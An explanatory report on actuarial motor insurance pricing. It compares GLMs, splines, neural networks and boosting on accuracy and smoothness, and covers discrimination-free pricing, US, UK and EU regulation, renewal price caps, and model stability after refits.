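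On six motor portfolios, the surrogate's deviance loss was on average 0.64% higher than the boosted model's, with a range of 0.03% to 1.80%. On the French data it was 0.92% higher. Henckaerts and colleagues do not mention a separate test set for this comparison, so the loss on new customers could be larger.

*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* uses held-out records. It builds surrogates for a model that combines boosting with a neural network.

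| Portfolio | Ordinary GLM | Surrogate GLM | Complex model | Accuracy lost by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.3817 | 0.3805 | 0.3782 | 0.6% |
| Belgium | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | 0.5279 | 0.5% |
| France | 0.2761 | 0.2738 | 0.2695 | 1.6% |

The French surrogate keeps about a third of the complex model's advantage over the ordinary GLM, and the Belgian one keeps about a sixth. The surrogate's improvement over the ordinary GLM was statistically significant only in France. For French claim severity, the surrogate's loss was 4% higher than the ordinary GLM's, so the method does not always help.

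Even when the average loss is small, the two models' predictions can also differ widely for individuals. For one high-risk Belgian profile, the surrogate built by Henckaerts and colleagues predicts 0.386 claims a year and the boosted model 0.285. For a 72-year-old French driver with a bonus-malus score of 190, the other study's surrogate predicts 0.361 and its complex model 0.519. If expected severity were the same, using the surrogate would raise the technical price by 36% for the Belgian profile and lower it by 30% for the French driver. Nobody can tell from a single profile which prediction is right, so the insurer should compare both models with actual claims for high-risk customers as a group.

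Grouping replaces many small bumps with fewer jumps at the edges of the groups. It does not guarantee that premiums move in the expected direction, but the actuary can edit the relativities by hand. The GLM will usually leave out bumps that affect only some customers, which helps if the bumps are noise but makes premiums less accurate if they are real.

### Adding a network to a GLM

Another approach keeps the GLM and trains a network to correct it. In the simplest version of this combined actuarial neural network,

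prediction = GLM prediction × exp(network output)

A more flexible version also learns how much weight to give each part. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* tests both versions and tries replacing the GLM with gradient boosting. The averages below cover six test sets per country.

| Claim frequency model | France | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.2443 | 0.5319 |
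| Gradient boosting | 0.2407 | 0.5300 |
| Plain network | 0.2407 | 0.5327 |
| GLM with network, fixed weights | 0.2439 | 0.5316 |
| GLM with network, learned weights | 0.2421 | 0.5294 |
| Boosting with network, learned weights | 0.2394 | 0.5288 |

With fixed weights, the network hardly improves on the GLM. The most accurate combination starts from a boosted tree model, so it is not built on a rate table and its predictions jump in steps, as the trees' do.

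The combined price can still be erratic when the network starts from a smooth GLM. If the GLM lowers a premium by 5% after a claim-free year and the network's correction rises by 7%, the customer pays 1.7% more. The insurer can prevent this by withholding the bonus-malus score from the network. In the simplest version, the combined model then has exactly the GLM's bonus-malus relativities. However, the network can no longer learn interactions with that score, which were the most valuable interactions in the French data. The study does not test this arrangement.

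### Should insurers use only models that people can read?

Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can read directly, and Laub and colleagues apply her argument to insurance. Many explanations produced after training only approximate the model, so they can be wrong for the customer who asks for one. Developers can even train a model so that common explanation tools miss its real logic. A readable model is also easier to debug, which can make it more accurate.

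Krúpová and colleagues add a technical reason involving Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among its inputs. Standard Shapley values match each factor's curve exactly in an additive model without interactions, but they do not isolate the effect of one factor in a network, where many factors can interact.

The best reply is that an insurer can check prices without reading the model. An ICE curve consists of the model's own predictions, not approximations of them, and the insurer can calculate one for every customer and every reachable renewal. Models that are meant to be readable can also be hard to read. The French surrogate GLM has nine interactions, and the one between brand and region has 231 combinations before grouping. Laub and colleagues acknowledge that a GLM with many variables may stop being interpretable. Accuracy also matters for fairness, because a model that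 is too simple can result in some customers paying for other people's claims.

For ordinary motor data, the case for readable models is stronger. The pairwise and additive networks were at least as accurate as plain networks in the published comparisons, so the insurer may have little to gain from a model nobody can read. Testing every ICE curve will find a bad jump, but it does not show which part of the model to change. The case for readable models could be weaker with driving-sensor data or images, where *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* expects deep learning to help more. On that paper's Norwegian portfolio, which had only four factors, a GLM was sufficient.

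### A decision table

An insurer can sensibly start with a spline model or a regularized GLM with a few tested pairwise interactions. It should move to a more complex model only if that model predicts clearly better on several held-out parts of the insurer's own data and the model's ICE curves still pass. The accuracy figures below compare each model's loss with that of a GLM in the same study, but the studies and test sets differ, so a difference of a few tenths of a per cent should not decide the choice. The filing column reflects US practice, where the NAIC's guidance has no appendix for neural networks.

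| Model | Guarantee | Accuracy | Number of interactions | Filing burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized GLM | Direction, if coefficients are ordered; jumps remain between categories | Probably close to the spline model | Few, chosen by the actuary | Low: rate tables |
| Spline additive model | No breaks in the curves; direction, if coefficients are ordered | 0.6% better (France) | Few, chosen by the actuary | Low: one curve per factor |
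| Surrogate GLM | None automatically, but the actuary can edit every relativity | 0.8% better (one French test set) | Nine in the French example | Low to medium: tables can be large |
| Additive network | Direction; smoothness only encouraged, and not for pairs | 0.4% better (Belgium, log-likelihood) | Five pairs in the Belgian example | Medium: every curve and heatmap |
| Boosting with a direction constraint | Direction; steps remain | 1.5% better without the constraint (France) | Many, limited by tree depth | Medium to high: no single table per factor |
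| Network with a built-in direction | Direction; no limit on steepness | Depends on the design | Unlimited | High: ICE curves and a premium calculator |
| ICEnet | None, though penalties encourage both properties | 0.9% better (France) | Unlimited | High: ICE curves and a premium calculator |
| GLM with a network correction | None, unless the network does not receive the factor | 0.2% to 0.9% better (France) | Unlimited in the correction | High: two models to explain |

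## Testing for unfair discrimination between groups

Smoothness and monotonicity limit how one customer's price changes along a rating factor, but not the price difference between men and women or between white and minority drivers. An insurer has to test for those differences separately, whichever model it chooses. It also has to decide which definition of fairness to test, because there are several and they can conflict.

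### Equal costs, similar people and protected groups

Actuaries have traditionally held that customers with the same expected cost should pay the same price, a principle close to the statutory rate standard in the United States. If women with a certain car have fewer claims than men with the same car, this principle supports charging the women less.

Individual fairness requires that similar people pay similar prices. Smooth rating curves help meet this requirement. Two drivers whose cars are five and six years old are much alike, but under a rough curve one of them can pay 6% more for no good reason.

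Group fairness compares people who differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that the law restricts insurers from using. Demographic parity requires premiums to have the same distribution in every group, even if expected costs differ. Conditional demographic parity requires this only among people who match on the rating factors that the regulator accepts as legitimate. A smooth premium curve does not guarantee either criterion, because it can rise steadily towards the cars or postcodes where one group is most common.

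### Proxy discrimination and the discrimination-free price

A model discriminates directly if it uses the protected attribute as a rating factor. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) explains that removing the attribute does not solve the problem, because the model can infer it from other factors. This is called proxy discrimination, and it can happen without the insurer intending it.

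Suppose that at one vehicle power, expected claims cost €500 a year for men and €300 for women. The portfolio as a whole is evenly split, but men hold 80% of the policies at this power. A network trained without sex learns the average cost of those policies:

0.8 × €500 + 0.2 × €300 = €460

The discrimination-free price uses the proportions of the whole portfolio instead:

0.5 × €500 + 0.5 × €300 = €400

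A woman who owns this car pays €60 more under the first price only because most other owners are men. In general, let x stand for the permitted rating factors, d for the protected attribute and μ(x, d) for the expected cost given both. Then

price without d = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

discrimination-free price = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P*(d)

P(d | x) is group d's share of customers with factors x, so it varies between customers. P*(d) is a weight for group d that is the same for every customer, usually the group's share of the portfolio.

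To apply the formula, the insurer trains the network with sex as an input. For each quote, it runs the network once with the customer's sex set to male and once with it set to female, then averages the two results using the fixed weights. This is a partial dependence calculation in which only sex varies. The insurer needs to know the sex of the customers in the training data, but not of the person asking for a quote.

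### A smooth curve that still depends on sex

The next table extends the example to four vehicle powers with equally many policies. At each power, women cost 60% as much as men.

| Vehicle power | Men's share | Men's cost | Women's cost | Price without sex | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | €410 | €246 | €279 | €328 |
| 6 | 40% | €440 | €264 | €334 | €352 |
| 7 | 60% | €470 | €282 | €395 | €376 |
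| 8 | 80% | €500 | €300 | €460 | €400 |

The price calculated without sex has perfect roughness and monotonicity scores, because its third differences are zero before rounding and it rises at every step. From the weakest car to the strongest, it rises by 65%, while the cost for a man or a woman rises by only 22%. The rest of the increase comes from the share of men, which grows as cars get stronger. The discrimination-free price rises by 22%.

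The tests for a justified jump would not catch this either, because claims do rise by 65% between these groups of cars, in the expected direction, and the pattern would persist from year to year. Adjusting the jump for the model's other rating factors would not reveal the problem, because sex is not one of them.

Removing the proxy effect does not make the two groups' premiums equal either. Under the price that ignores sex, men would pay €397 on average and women €337. Under the discrimination-free price, the averages would be €376 and €352. The remaining €24 difference arises because men choose more powerful cars. Demographic parity would require the insurer to remove this difference too, whereas equal prices for equal expected cost would mean charging men €470 and women €264.

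*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) proves by counterexample that a price can avoid proxy discrimination without achieving group fairness, and can satisfy demographic parity while still discriminating by proxy. In one example, if sex and age were strongly correlated, the average price gap between women and men could be larger under the discrimination-free price than under the price from a model that leaves out sex.

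### Objections

The main practical obstacle is the need for protected data, because many insurers do not hold data on ethnicity and customers may not want to provide it. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem with a network that needs protected data for only part of the portfolio. The network predicts the missing attribute as well as a separate cost for each group. It clearly outperformed a network trained only on the complete records, but the test used synthetic data. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) extends the approach to privatised protected data.

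The formula can also change the total premium. In the table, the average cost is €367 but the average discrimination-free price is €364, so the insurer would collect 0.8% too little. Such a shortfall can usually arise with the multiplicative effects of a typical rating model, but not if the protected attribute adds the same number of euros to every customer's cost. To correct it, the insurer can raise every price by 0.8% or give men a weight of 51.6% instead of 50%. In this example, either correction raises the €400 price to about €403.

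The discrimination-free price is also less accurate. In the 2024 paper's invented health portfolio, the mean squared error was 100 with full information, 197 without sex and 218 for the discrimination-free price. If a competitor may use sex, it can offer the lower-cost group a lower price and leave the insurer with the higher-cost group. A market-wide ban on using sex removes that risk, but the lower-cost group still subsidizes the higher-cost group.

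The formula also needs predictions for men and women at every combination of the other factors. If almost no women own a certain car, the network has to extrapolate, as it does when an ICE curve includes a 20-year-old with the best bonus-malus score. A group with few claims may get poor predictions for reasons unrelated to proxies, and averaging over the groups does not correct those predictions.

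The formula is not a legal test, and Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that it matches the definition of indirect discrimination in any jurisdiction. Legal definitions often require an actual disadvantage to a protected group and may allow a practice that serves a legitimate aim.

### Colorado, New York and the European Union

Colorado has the most specific US rules. Its statute defines unfair discrimination more broadly than ordinary rating law does. The definition covers the use of external data and models that correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, when the outcome is worse than the link to losses and costs can justify.

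The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's governance rules from life insurance to private motor and health cover on 15 October 2025. It applies to insurers that use external consumer data, or models built on such data. These data include credit scores, locations, court records and telematics (data on how a person drives). An insurer that uses none of this must file an annual attestation instead.

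Insurers covered by the rules need a framework, overseen by the board or a board committee, for determining whether these data and models may cause unfair discrimination by race. They must keep a version-controlled inventory of models, explain material changes to the inventory, and monitor the models for drift. Motor insurers had to submit their first full compliance report by 1 July 2026 and must report every year after that.

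The testing rules are less advanced. In 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* set out tests for life insurance underwriting, with sections on estimating race and on checking approval decisions, premium rates and individual variables. Colorado has still not adopted a testing standard for motor insurance. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, insurers need not describe quantitative tests in their annual reports until the state adopts a standard. The governance duties already apply, so motor insurers must look for racial discrimination even though there is no official test for it.

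In a July 2024 circular letter on underwriting and pricing, New York's Department of Financial Services said insurers should first assess whether their external data or AI systems have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If so, they should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then for a less discriminatory alternative. A circular letter explains how the department interprets existing law and is not a new statute. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) still lists the letter among current requirements, but insurers should check with the department for later changes before filing.

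The European Union's ban on sex-based premiums follows from the 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment (Case C-236/09). Directive 2004/113/EC had let member states permit such premiums where sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice struck down that exception with effect from 21 December 2012. Lindholm and colleagues described the ban as current law in 2024, and nothing suggests that the EU has relaxed it since. The UK has also kept the ban. Insurers there have been unable to use gender in motor pricing since December 2012 (Burning Cost, 2026).

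Under the European Commission's guidelines on the judgment, insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. The Commission gives engine size as an example, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. An insurer could therefore defend using vehicle power in the worked example, but it would have more trouble defending the part of the 65% rise that exists only because power correlates with sex.

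### A test on Illinois premiums

Huang and Hooker tested quotes from 34 Illinois motor insurers, using data that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. Every quote was for the same 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only the insurer and the zip code changed. In 104 of the 923 zip codes, at least half the population was non-white.

The average premium was $482 in those areas and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5%, while the state's measure of claims cost was only 11.6% higher. For each insurer, Huang and Hooker then fitted

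ln(premium) = α + β × A + γ × ln(state risk) + ψ × C + r

where A is 1 for a majority-minority zip code, C is 1 for Chicago and r is what the formula leaves unexplained. The estimated premium gap is exp(β) − 1.

A rating model always returns the same price for the same details, so r is not random noise, and the usual formula for the margin of error in β does not apply. Huang and Hooker instead used a robust formula, which gave margins between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones for individual insurers.

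They also reversed the burden of proof. In an ordinary significance test, an insurer can pass because the sample is too small to detect a gap. In their test, the insurer passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within a tolerance fixed in advance, and fails only if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result counts as insufficient information. The tolerance was $18.51 a year (5% of the average premium), together with a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25.

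All 34 insurers failed the test. The adjusted premium gap between groups ranged from $34 to $158 a year, or 9% to 43%. Insurers at the lower end met the ratio limit and exceeded only the dollar limit, so whether an insurer fails depends partly on the chosen tolerance.

The results do not prove that any insurer broke the law. The risk measure was an aggregate claims cost for each zip code from 2012 to 2014, not each insurer's own expected cost, and the formula allowed for only two legitimate factors. The data also describe neighbourhoods, not individual drivers. The original investigation, which *B-Fair* (2026) summarises, found that 33 of the 34 insurers charged premiums at least 10% higher in minority areas than in other areas of comparable risk. The newer analysis tests those prices better, but it uses the same quotes and so provides no evidence about current prices.

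Huang and Hooker also tested for proxy discrimination by checking whether the coefficient on state risk changed when they added the protected attribute, A. It changed by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves, for 16 insurers. This method can miss proxy discrimination when an insurer audits its own model. If the regression already contains every rating factor in a flexible form, those factors determine the price exactly, so adding sex or race changes nothing and the worked example would pass.

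The insurer can avoid this by running the comparison on claims costs. In the example, costs rise by about €60 per step of vehicle power in a linear regression that leaves out sex, and by €24 in one that includes it.

### Evidence from the UK and Italy

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had much better data. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million real policies from 2019 to early 2024. They did not know customers' ethnicity, so they used the ethnic make-up of census areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Their regression controlled for each insurer's own expected claims cost, the customer's age, urban or rural location and details of the policy.

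| Area | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Luton's difference was almost £300 before these adjustments. *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates* (Croucher, 2025) reported the study that December. The study's main finding is that expected claims explain most of the higher premiums in minority areas. The £28 might reflect other expenses, extra caution where data are scarce, or risks that the expected cost leaves out.

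This is good evidence against a large surcharge on top of expected claims. It is weaker evidence against proxy discrimination, because the expected cost comes from the insurers' own models. In the worked example, the network's expected cost for the woman is €460, the same as her price, so there is no unexplained difference. Comparing expected with actual claims cannot rule out proxy discrimination either, because €460 is the correct average for everyone with that car. Barakov and colleagues found that expected and actual claims moved broadly together across areas, but 53% of the values for actual claims were missing or zero, too many for their regression.

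*Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of Italian car insurance, found that gender and birthplace influenced quoted prices despite rules against discrimination.

### Testing again after smoothing

Smoothing changes which customers pay for which claims, so it can change the difference in average price between groups even if the total premium stays the same. Suppose cover costs €400 at a bonus-malus score of 95 and €500 at 100, with equally many policies at each score. Women hold 70% of the policies at 95 and 30% of those at 100. If heavy smoothing sets every price at €450, the average price rises from €430 to €450 for women and falls from €470 to €450 for other customers.

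| | Before smoothing | After smoothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | €430 | €450 | +€20 |
| Men | €470 | €450 | −€20 |

Smoothing removes the gap between the groups, which satisfies demographic parity. But if the step in cost was real, women now pay €20 more than their claims justify. With a different pattern of costs, the same smoothing could widen the gap. An insurer that ran its group tests only on the unconstrained network would miss both effects.

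On the French data, ICEnet greatly flattened the curve at the worst bonus-malus scores, which would lower premiums for any group that is common at those scores. This is a reason for concern, but nobody appears to have measured how smoothing changes disparities between protected groups. Researchers could not measure this for sex with the French data, because sex is not among the nine rating factors. The Belgian data do record sex, so researchers could start there.

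The order of the steps also matters. If the insurer trains the model with sex as an input and smooths the curves for men and women separately before averaging them, the discrimination-free price keeps the benefit of smoothing. An average with fixed weights cannot be rougher than the rougher of the two curves, and it rises wherever both do. The insurer can then correct the total premium and run the group tests on the final price. It should repeat the tests after every refit, because new data can change both the curves and the mix of customers at each point on them.

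## Moving existing customers to the new prices

A new model can pass every test described so far and still raise some existing customers' premiums by a third at their next renewal. The insurer should find those customers before it files the rates. It can then phase in the increases, but this means charging those customers less than new customers with the same risk.

### Re-pricing the current book

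Rate disruption is the spread of premium changes that existing customers would see under a new rating plan. To measure it, the insurer prices every current policy under both the old and new plans, using the same date and customer details so that birthdays and recent claims do not affect the comparison.

The August 2020 draft of the NAIC white paper lists the results that a US regulator may want to see.

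| Element | Information | Level |
|---|---|---|
| C.7.a | The five rating variables behind the largest swings in renewal premiums, and the five with the widest spread of effects | 4 |
| C.7.c | The effect on renewals, and anything management does to soften it | 2 |
| C.7.d | The distribution of percentage or dollar changes, the largest increases, and enough detail to explain them to individual customers | 2 |
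| C.7.e | The distribution of policies across the model's output variables, and the effect of the rate changes on each group and overall | 3 |

Appendix D of the draft contains a template that charts premium changes for an invented portfolio of 1,994 policyholders, with and without a cap on how far a premium may move at one renewal. The two charts compare as follows, with the changes grouped into wider bands.

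| Premium change | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of more than 15% | 222 | 0 |
| Fall of up to 15% | 815 | 1,037 |
| No change | 12 | 12 |
| Rise of less than 20% | 912 | 945 |
| Rise of 20% or more | 33 | 0 |

A regulator who saw only the capped figures would not know that at least 255 customers still had further to go.

The template then examines the policy with the largest dollar increase. A 33-year-old man and a 32-year-old woman in Reno, Nevada, insure a Tesla and a Mercedes. Their premium rises by $306.60, or 12%, from $2,555.00 to $2,861.60.

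| Cause | Increase | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity for the man's age | 3.15% | $80.48 |
| Relativity for the woman's age | 3.23% | $85.13 |
| Rating symbol of the Mercedes | 2.45% | $66.65 |
| Factor for the property damage limit | 1.55% | $43.20 |
| Factor for the medical payments limit | 1.10% | $31.14 |
| Total | 12.00% | $306.60 |

The percentages add up to only 11.48% because they compound. Each dollar amount depends on the order of the steps. The man's age adds $80.48 as the first step but would add $87.39 as the last.

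The insurer should list the largest percentage increases separately, since a 30% rise on a $400 policy is $120 and would not appear among the largest dollar increases.

With a GLM, the insurer can trace the premium changes by replacing the old tables of relativities one at a time. A neural network has no tables to replace, so splitting one customer's increase among the rating factors takes another method, which the next section covers. For the whole book, the insurer can still group policies by factors such as vehicle age and driver age, and compare the average change and the spread in each group. Overlaying the old and new ICE curves of the worst-affected customers will show whether a bump in the new curve caused the rise.

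Insurers often record some inputs when a customer joins and never update them, so these inputs need separate attention. The NAIC gives prior insurer and past claim history as examples. A customer whose record has improved since joining could get a premium increase based on old information.

### A 10% cap on a 35% increase

Suppose a customer's premium is due to rise from €600 to €810, and the insurer caps increases at 10% per renewal.

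| Renewal | Full premium | Capped premium | Uncollected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €810 | €660.00 | €150.00 |
| Second | €810 | €726.00 | €84.00 |
| Third | €810 | €798.60 | €11.40 |
| Fourth | €810 | €810.00 | €0 |

The insurer forgoes €245.40 over three years. A new customer with the same risk pays €810 from the start.

Insurers that cap premium increases sometimes recover part of the lost revenue by capping decreases too. With a 10% cap, a customer whose premium should fall from €810 to €600 would pay €729 and €656.10 at the next two renewals, a total of €185.10 more than under the new model.

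The NAIC warns that some efforts to soften increases may substantially weaken the connection between premiums and expected costs, so some states may view them as unfairly discriminatory. This objection follows from the statutory standard, because two people with the same expected costs pay €660 and €810 here and differ only in when they bought the policy.

Insurers answer that a cap is temporary and protects customers from a sudden increase. The consultancy Pearson Ham describes how insurers traditionally fine-tuned new models on new customers, then used caps and collars (limits in both directions) to move existing customers gradually. The argument is reasonable for a short transition, especially when the new price is uncertain, but it weakens the longer the cap lasts. It hardly applies to customers who are overpaying because of a limit on decreases.

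### What states allow

Washington permits caps within narrow limits. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Rate stability rules*, a cap on personal policies may last no more than three years and may not hold annual changes below 10%. The state treats a cap that breaks these rules as unfairly discriminatory. An insurer also cannot use a cap to split a 21% increase for all policyholders into two increases of 10%.

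A tight cap can postpone a large increase instead of preventing it. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Speed to Market Tools for Rate Stability Rules* (2019) gives the example of a premium due to rise by 80%. With a 10% cap for three renewals, the customer faces a 35.2% increase at the fourth. A cap of about 16% would spread the rise almost evenly over all four. The office requires a histogram of uncapped premium changes, which would reveal such cases.

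Virginia gives insurers more time. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Rules Governing Rate Stabilization in Property and Casualty Insurance* (2016), capped premiums should reach the full rates within five years, unless the insurer justifies a longer period. An insurer may cap increases alone or both increases and decreases, but not decreases alone. A capping plan must not be designed to raise more total revenue than the uncapped rates would.

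Virginia also requires later rate filings to use uncapped premiums. Otherwise an insurer could measure its costs against the €660 it collected, conclude it needed another 23%, and ask for an increase the state had already accepted.

Both states restrict caps to changes the insurer makes, such as a revised rating plan. Washington explicitly excludes changes in policyholder characteristics. Such a cap would therefore not normally apply if a rough curve adds 6% when a car turns six, so the insurer has to correct the curve.

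In New York, filings that an insurer can use without prior approval may not change a private motor premium by more than 30% in 12 months, under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Rules and standards governing nonbusiness automobile insurance policy premium change limitations*. The insurer must meet this limit by adjusting its base rates or rating factors, not by capping an individual's premium as a final step. The rise from €600 to €810 would exceed the limit, and any reduction made to comply would also apply to new customers with the same details. Because of the state's new prior approval rule, insurers should check which filings the 30% limit still covers.

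A state can also set the cap itself. Florida law limits annual increases at Citizens, the state-backed insurer. According to Citizens' *2024 Commercial Lines Rate Cap Change* (2023), base rates for its commercial policies could rise by no more than 13% a year from March 2024, with exceptions such as changes in coverage.

### Pricing by willingness to pay

An ordinary cap applies the same limit to everyone whose premium would rise too far. Price optimization sets a price partly according to how the customer is likely to react. Suppose two customers' premiums are both due to rise from €600 to €810, and the insurer predicts that only one of them will shop around. If it limits the increase for that customer alone, it charges the other more for being loyal, even if it calls the discount a cap.

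Virginia bans this use of caps. An insurer there may not control premium changes according to an individual's predicted price elasticity of demand, which is how strongly price affects the customer's decision to buy. The general US rating standard supports the same restriction, since a customer's reluctance to shop around does not raise expected claims. An insurer should therefore keep predictions of who will leave separate from the model that sets the rates, and apply any cap according to a published rule.

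### The UK ban on higher renewal prices

Before 2022, many UK insurers raised prices each year for customers who stayed, a practice called price walking. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) report in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* that most firms identified the customers least likely to switch and used this when setting prices. Some loyal customers paid very high premiums as a result.

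Since 1 January 2022, the FCA's *ICOBS 6B.2 Setting renewal prices* has prohibited home and motor insurers from setting a renewal price above the equivalent new business price, which is what the same customer would pay as a new customer. The insurer compares the two prices when it prepares the renewal notice, and it must assume the same sales channel and payment method as when the customer first bought the policy, according to ICSR.

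The ban covers price differences due to tenure, so insurers can still price differences in risk. For example, an insurer may add a fraud loading for new customers and remove it once the risk has passed. According to Health & Protection, insurers can also set different margins for different groups of new customers, as long as renewing customers in each group do not pay more than new ones. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices* (2023) adds that firms must not systematically discriminate by tenure when they calculate the equivalent new business price.

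An erratic premium can comply with all of this. If a network's price is 6% higher for a six-year-old car, the renewal price is lawful under this rule as long as a new customer with the same car would pay as much.

The ban changes how insurers can introduce a new model. A customer whose premium should fall from €810 to €600 must get the whole reduction at once, because an intermediate price of €729 would exceed what a new customer pays. The rule sets only an upper limit, so an insurer could apparently still phase in an increase, but it could no longer recover the cost by delaying other customers' reductions. Testing a model on new customers is also riskier than before, because any price cut in the trial lowers the maximum renewal price for existing customers with the same details. Pearson Ham expected the ban to remove insurers' safety net and make model updates high-risk.

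Chan and colleagues, who work at the FCA, compared average prices before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Motor: extra paid by new customers | £20.76 | £109.19 |
| Home: extra paid by existing customers | £95.38 | £49.17 |

They see the wider motor gap as a sign of success because existing motor customers are lower risk on average and had been overpaying. The remaining gap in the home market does not necessarily mean that price walking continues. When the FCA investigated individual firms, it generally found technical errors or differences that the firms could explain.

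Inflation was high during this period, so the simple comparison does not show how much the ban itself changed prices. A separate analysis designed to isolate the ban's effect found a fall of £6.63 per motor policy. The estimated saving over ten years is about £1.6 billion (range £163 million to £3.0 billion), less than the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast. The analysis found no statistically significant effect on home premiums. Firms' ongoing compliance costs were higher than forecast (£1.2 million instead of £0.7 million for large firms), but reporting was voluntary and firms with high costs may have been more likely to respond.

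On this evidence, the ban probably helped motor customers modestly on average. It seems to have had a larger effect on which customers pay more.

### Why a refit moves prices

Customers will face more disruption after they reach the new prices, because the insurer will retrain the model on newer data. *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) explains that a complete refit often changes how much each rating factor contributes. Rating factors are correlated, so a model can divide the same effect between, say, driver age and bonus-malus score in several ways. The division matters little for a typical driver but can greatly change the price for someone with an unusual combination of factors, especially where data are scarce. Variation between training runs adds further changes.

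Many individual predictions can change when a model is replaced, even if overall accuracy barely does. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models that classify 90% and 91% of cases correctly. They could disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%.

Insurance prices are amounts instead of classes, so an insurer needs a measure of how far they move. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* uses the mean relative dislocation:

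MRD = (1/n) × sum over i of |new predictionᵢ − old predictionᵢ| ÷ old predictionᵢ

An MRD of 5% means that predictions move by 5% on average, up or down. To simulate an update, the study trained an old model on a random 70% of each dataset and a new model on the full dataset, holding back some records for testing each time. The added records came from the same population, so the underlying risk had not changed and any movement came from the way each model was estimated.

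The next table shows the results for Belgian claim frequency. In the anchored version, which the study calls sequential modelling, the new model learns only a correction to the old one.

| Model | MRD, ordinary refit | Test loss | MRD, anchored refit | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 1.7% | 0.5371 | 1.7% | 0.5371 |
| Additive model with splines | 3.2% | 0.5368 | Not tested | Not tested |
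| Explainable boosting machine | 6.1% | 0.5346 | 2.4% | 0.5352 |
| Gradient boosting | 7.5% | 0.5327 | 2.1% | 0.5326 |

The most accurate model changed prices the most, by more than a full claim-free discount. In the additive model and the explainable boosting machine, much of the instability came from sparse data, such as that for the oldest cars. In the explainable boosting machine, it also came from interactions that only one of the two versions included.

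### Keeping the new model close to the old one

Anchoring has the same form as a GLM with a network correction, except that the old model replaces the GLM. Training starts from a correction of zero and changes it only as far as needed to fit the data. Across three datasets and models of frequency, severity and total cost, anchoring reduced the MRD of the two boosted models by 31% to 88%, usually while increasing loss by less than 1%.

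Keeping the old training settings, such as tree depth, is also useful. In the Belgian example, an ordinary refit of the gradient boosting model changed the maximum depth from three to five. Holding it at three reduced the MRD from 7.5% to 4.0% and left the test loss almost unchanged.

The study did not test a neural network, and it favored anchoring by leaving the true risk unchanged. An anchored model might adapt too slowly after a real change in risk. It can also carry forward a bump in the old curve that nobody justified, so the insurer should correct that curve first and apply any smoothness penalty to the combined prediction.

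Another method is to keep both models and combine their outputs. Adam and Haibe-Kains (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, found that this reduced the number of changed predictions more than existing methods did on images, text and tabular data. An insurer could set every price halfway between those of the old and new models. In the earlier example, both the existing customer and the new one would pay €705. Unlike a cap, this does not make prices depend on when people joined, but it delays a justified change for everyone.

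Bagging can also help. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that bagging reduces disagreement between models trained on different samples from the same population, though the paper concerns scientific predictions such as which molecules to test.

Before limiting the changes in premiums, the insurer should estimate how much of the change is noise. It can train the new model several times, on resampled data and with different seeds, and calculate the MRD between those versions. If the old and new models differ by 7% on average, but the new versions differ from each other by 6%, most of the change could be due to chance, and the insurer would have little basis for passing it on to customers.

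### Monitoring after launch

Brauer and colleagues note that insurers often refit their models on a fixed schedule, such as every year or two. A fixed schedule can cause disruption for no benefit, or leave a model in use after risks have changed. They propose tests on new claims to decide whether to refit.

The insurer first calculates the Gini score, which measures how well the model ranks customers by risk. A score of zero means no ranking ability and 1 is perfect. The insurer repeatedly resamples the old test data to estimate the score's mean and standard deviation, and then calculates

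z = (new score − old mean) ÷ old standard deviation

A value below −1.96 is evidence at the 5% level that the ranking has deteriorated, which suggests refitting the model. If the ranking still holds, the insurer compares predicted and actual claims for the whole portfolio and within groups of customers with similar predictions. When only the overall level is wrong, for example because of inflation, the insurer can adjust that level and keep the model. Errors within the groups require a more detailed update.

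These tests need a lot of data. On the French portfolio, with simulated claims and 67,801 test records, the Gini score averaged 0.283 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The score would have to fall below about 0.26 to trigger the test. With 10,000 records, it would have to fall to about 0.22, so a small insurer could miss a serious decline.

The results also arrive late. In the annual cycle that Brauer and colleagues describe, an insurer builds a model in 2024 from claims up to 2023 and uses it to set 2025 prices. A change in driving that begins in 2025 would therefore not affect a refitted model's prices until 2027.

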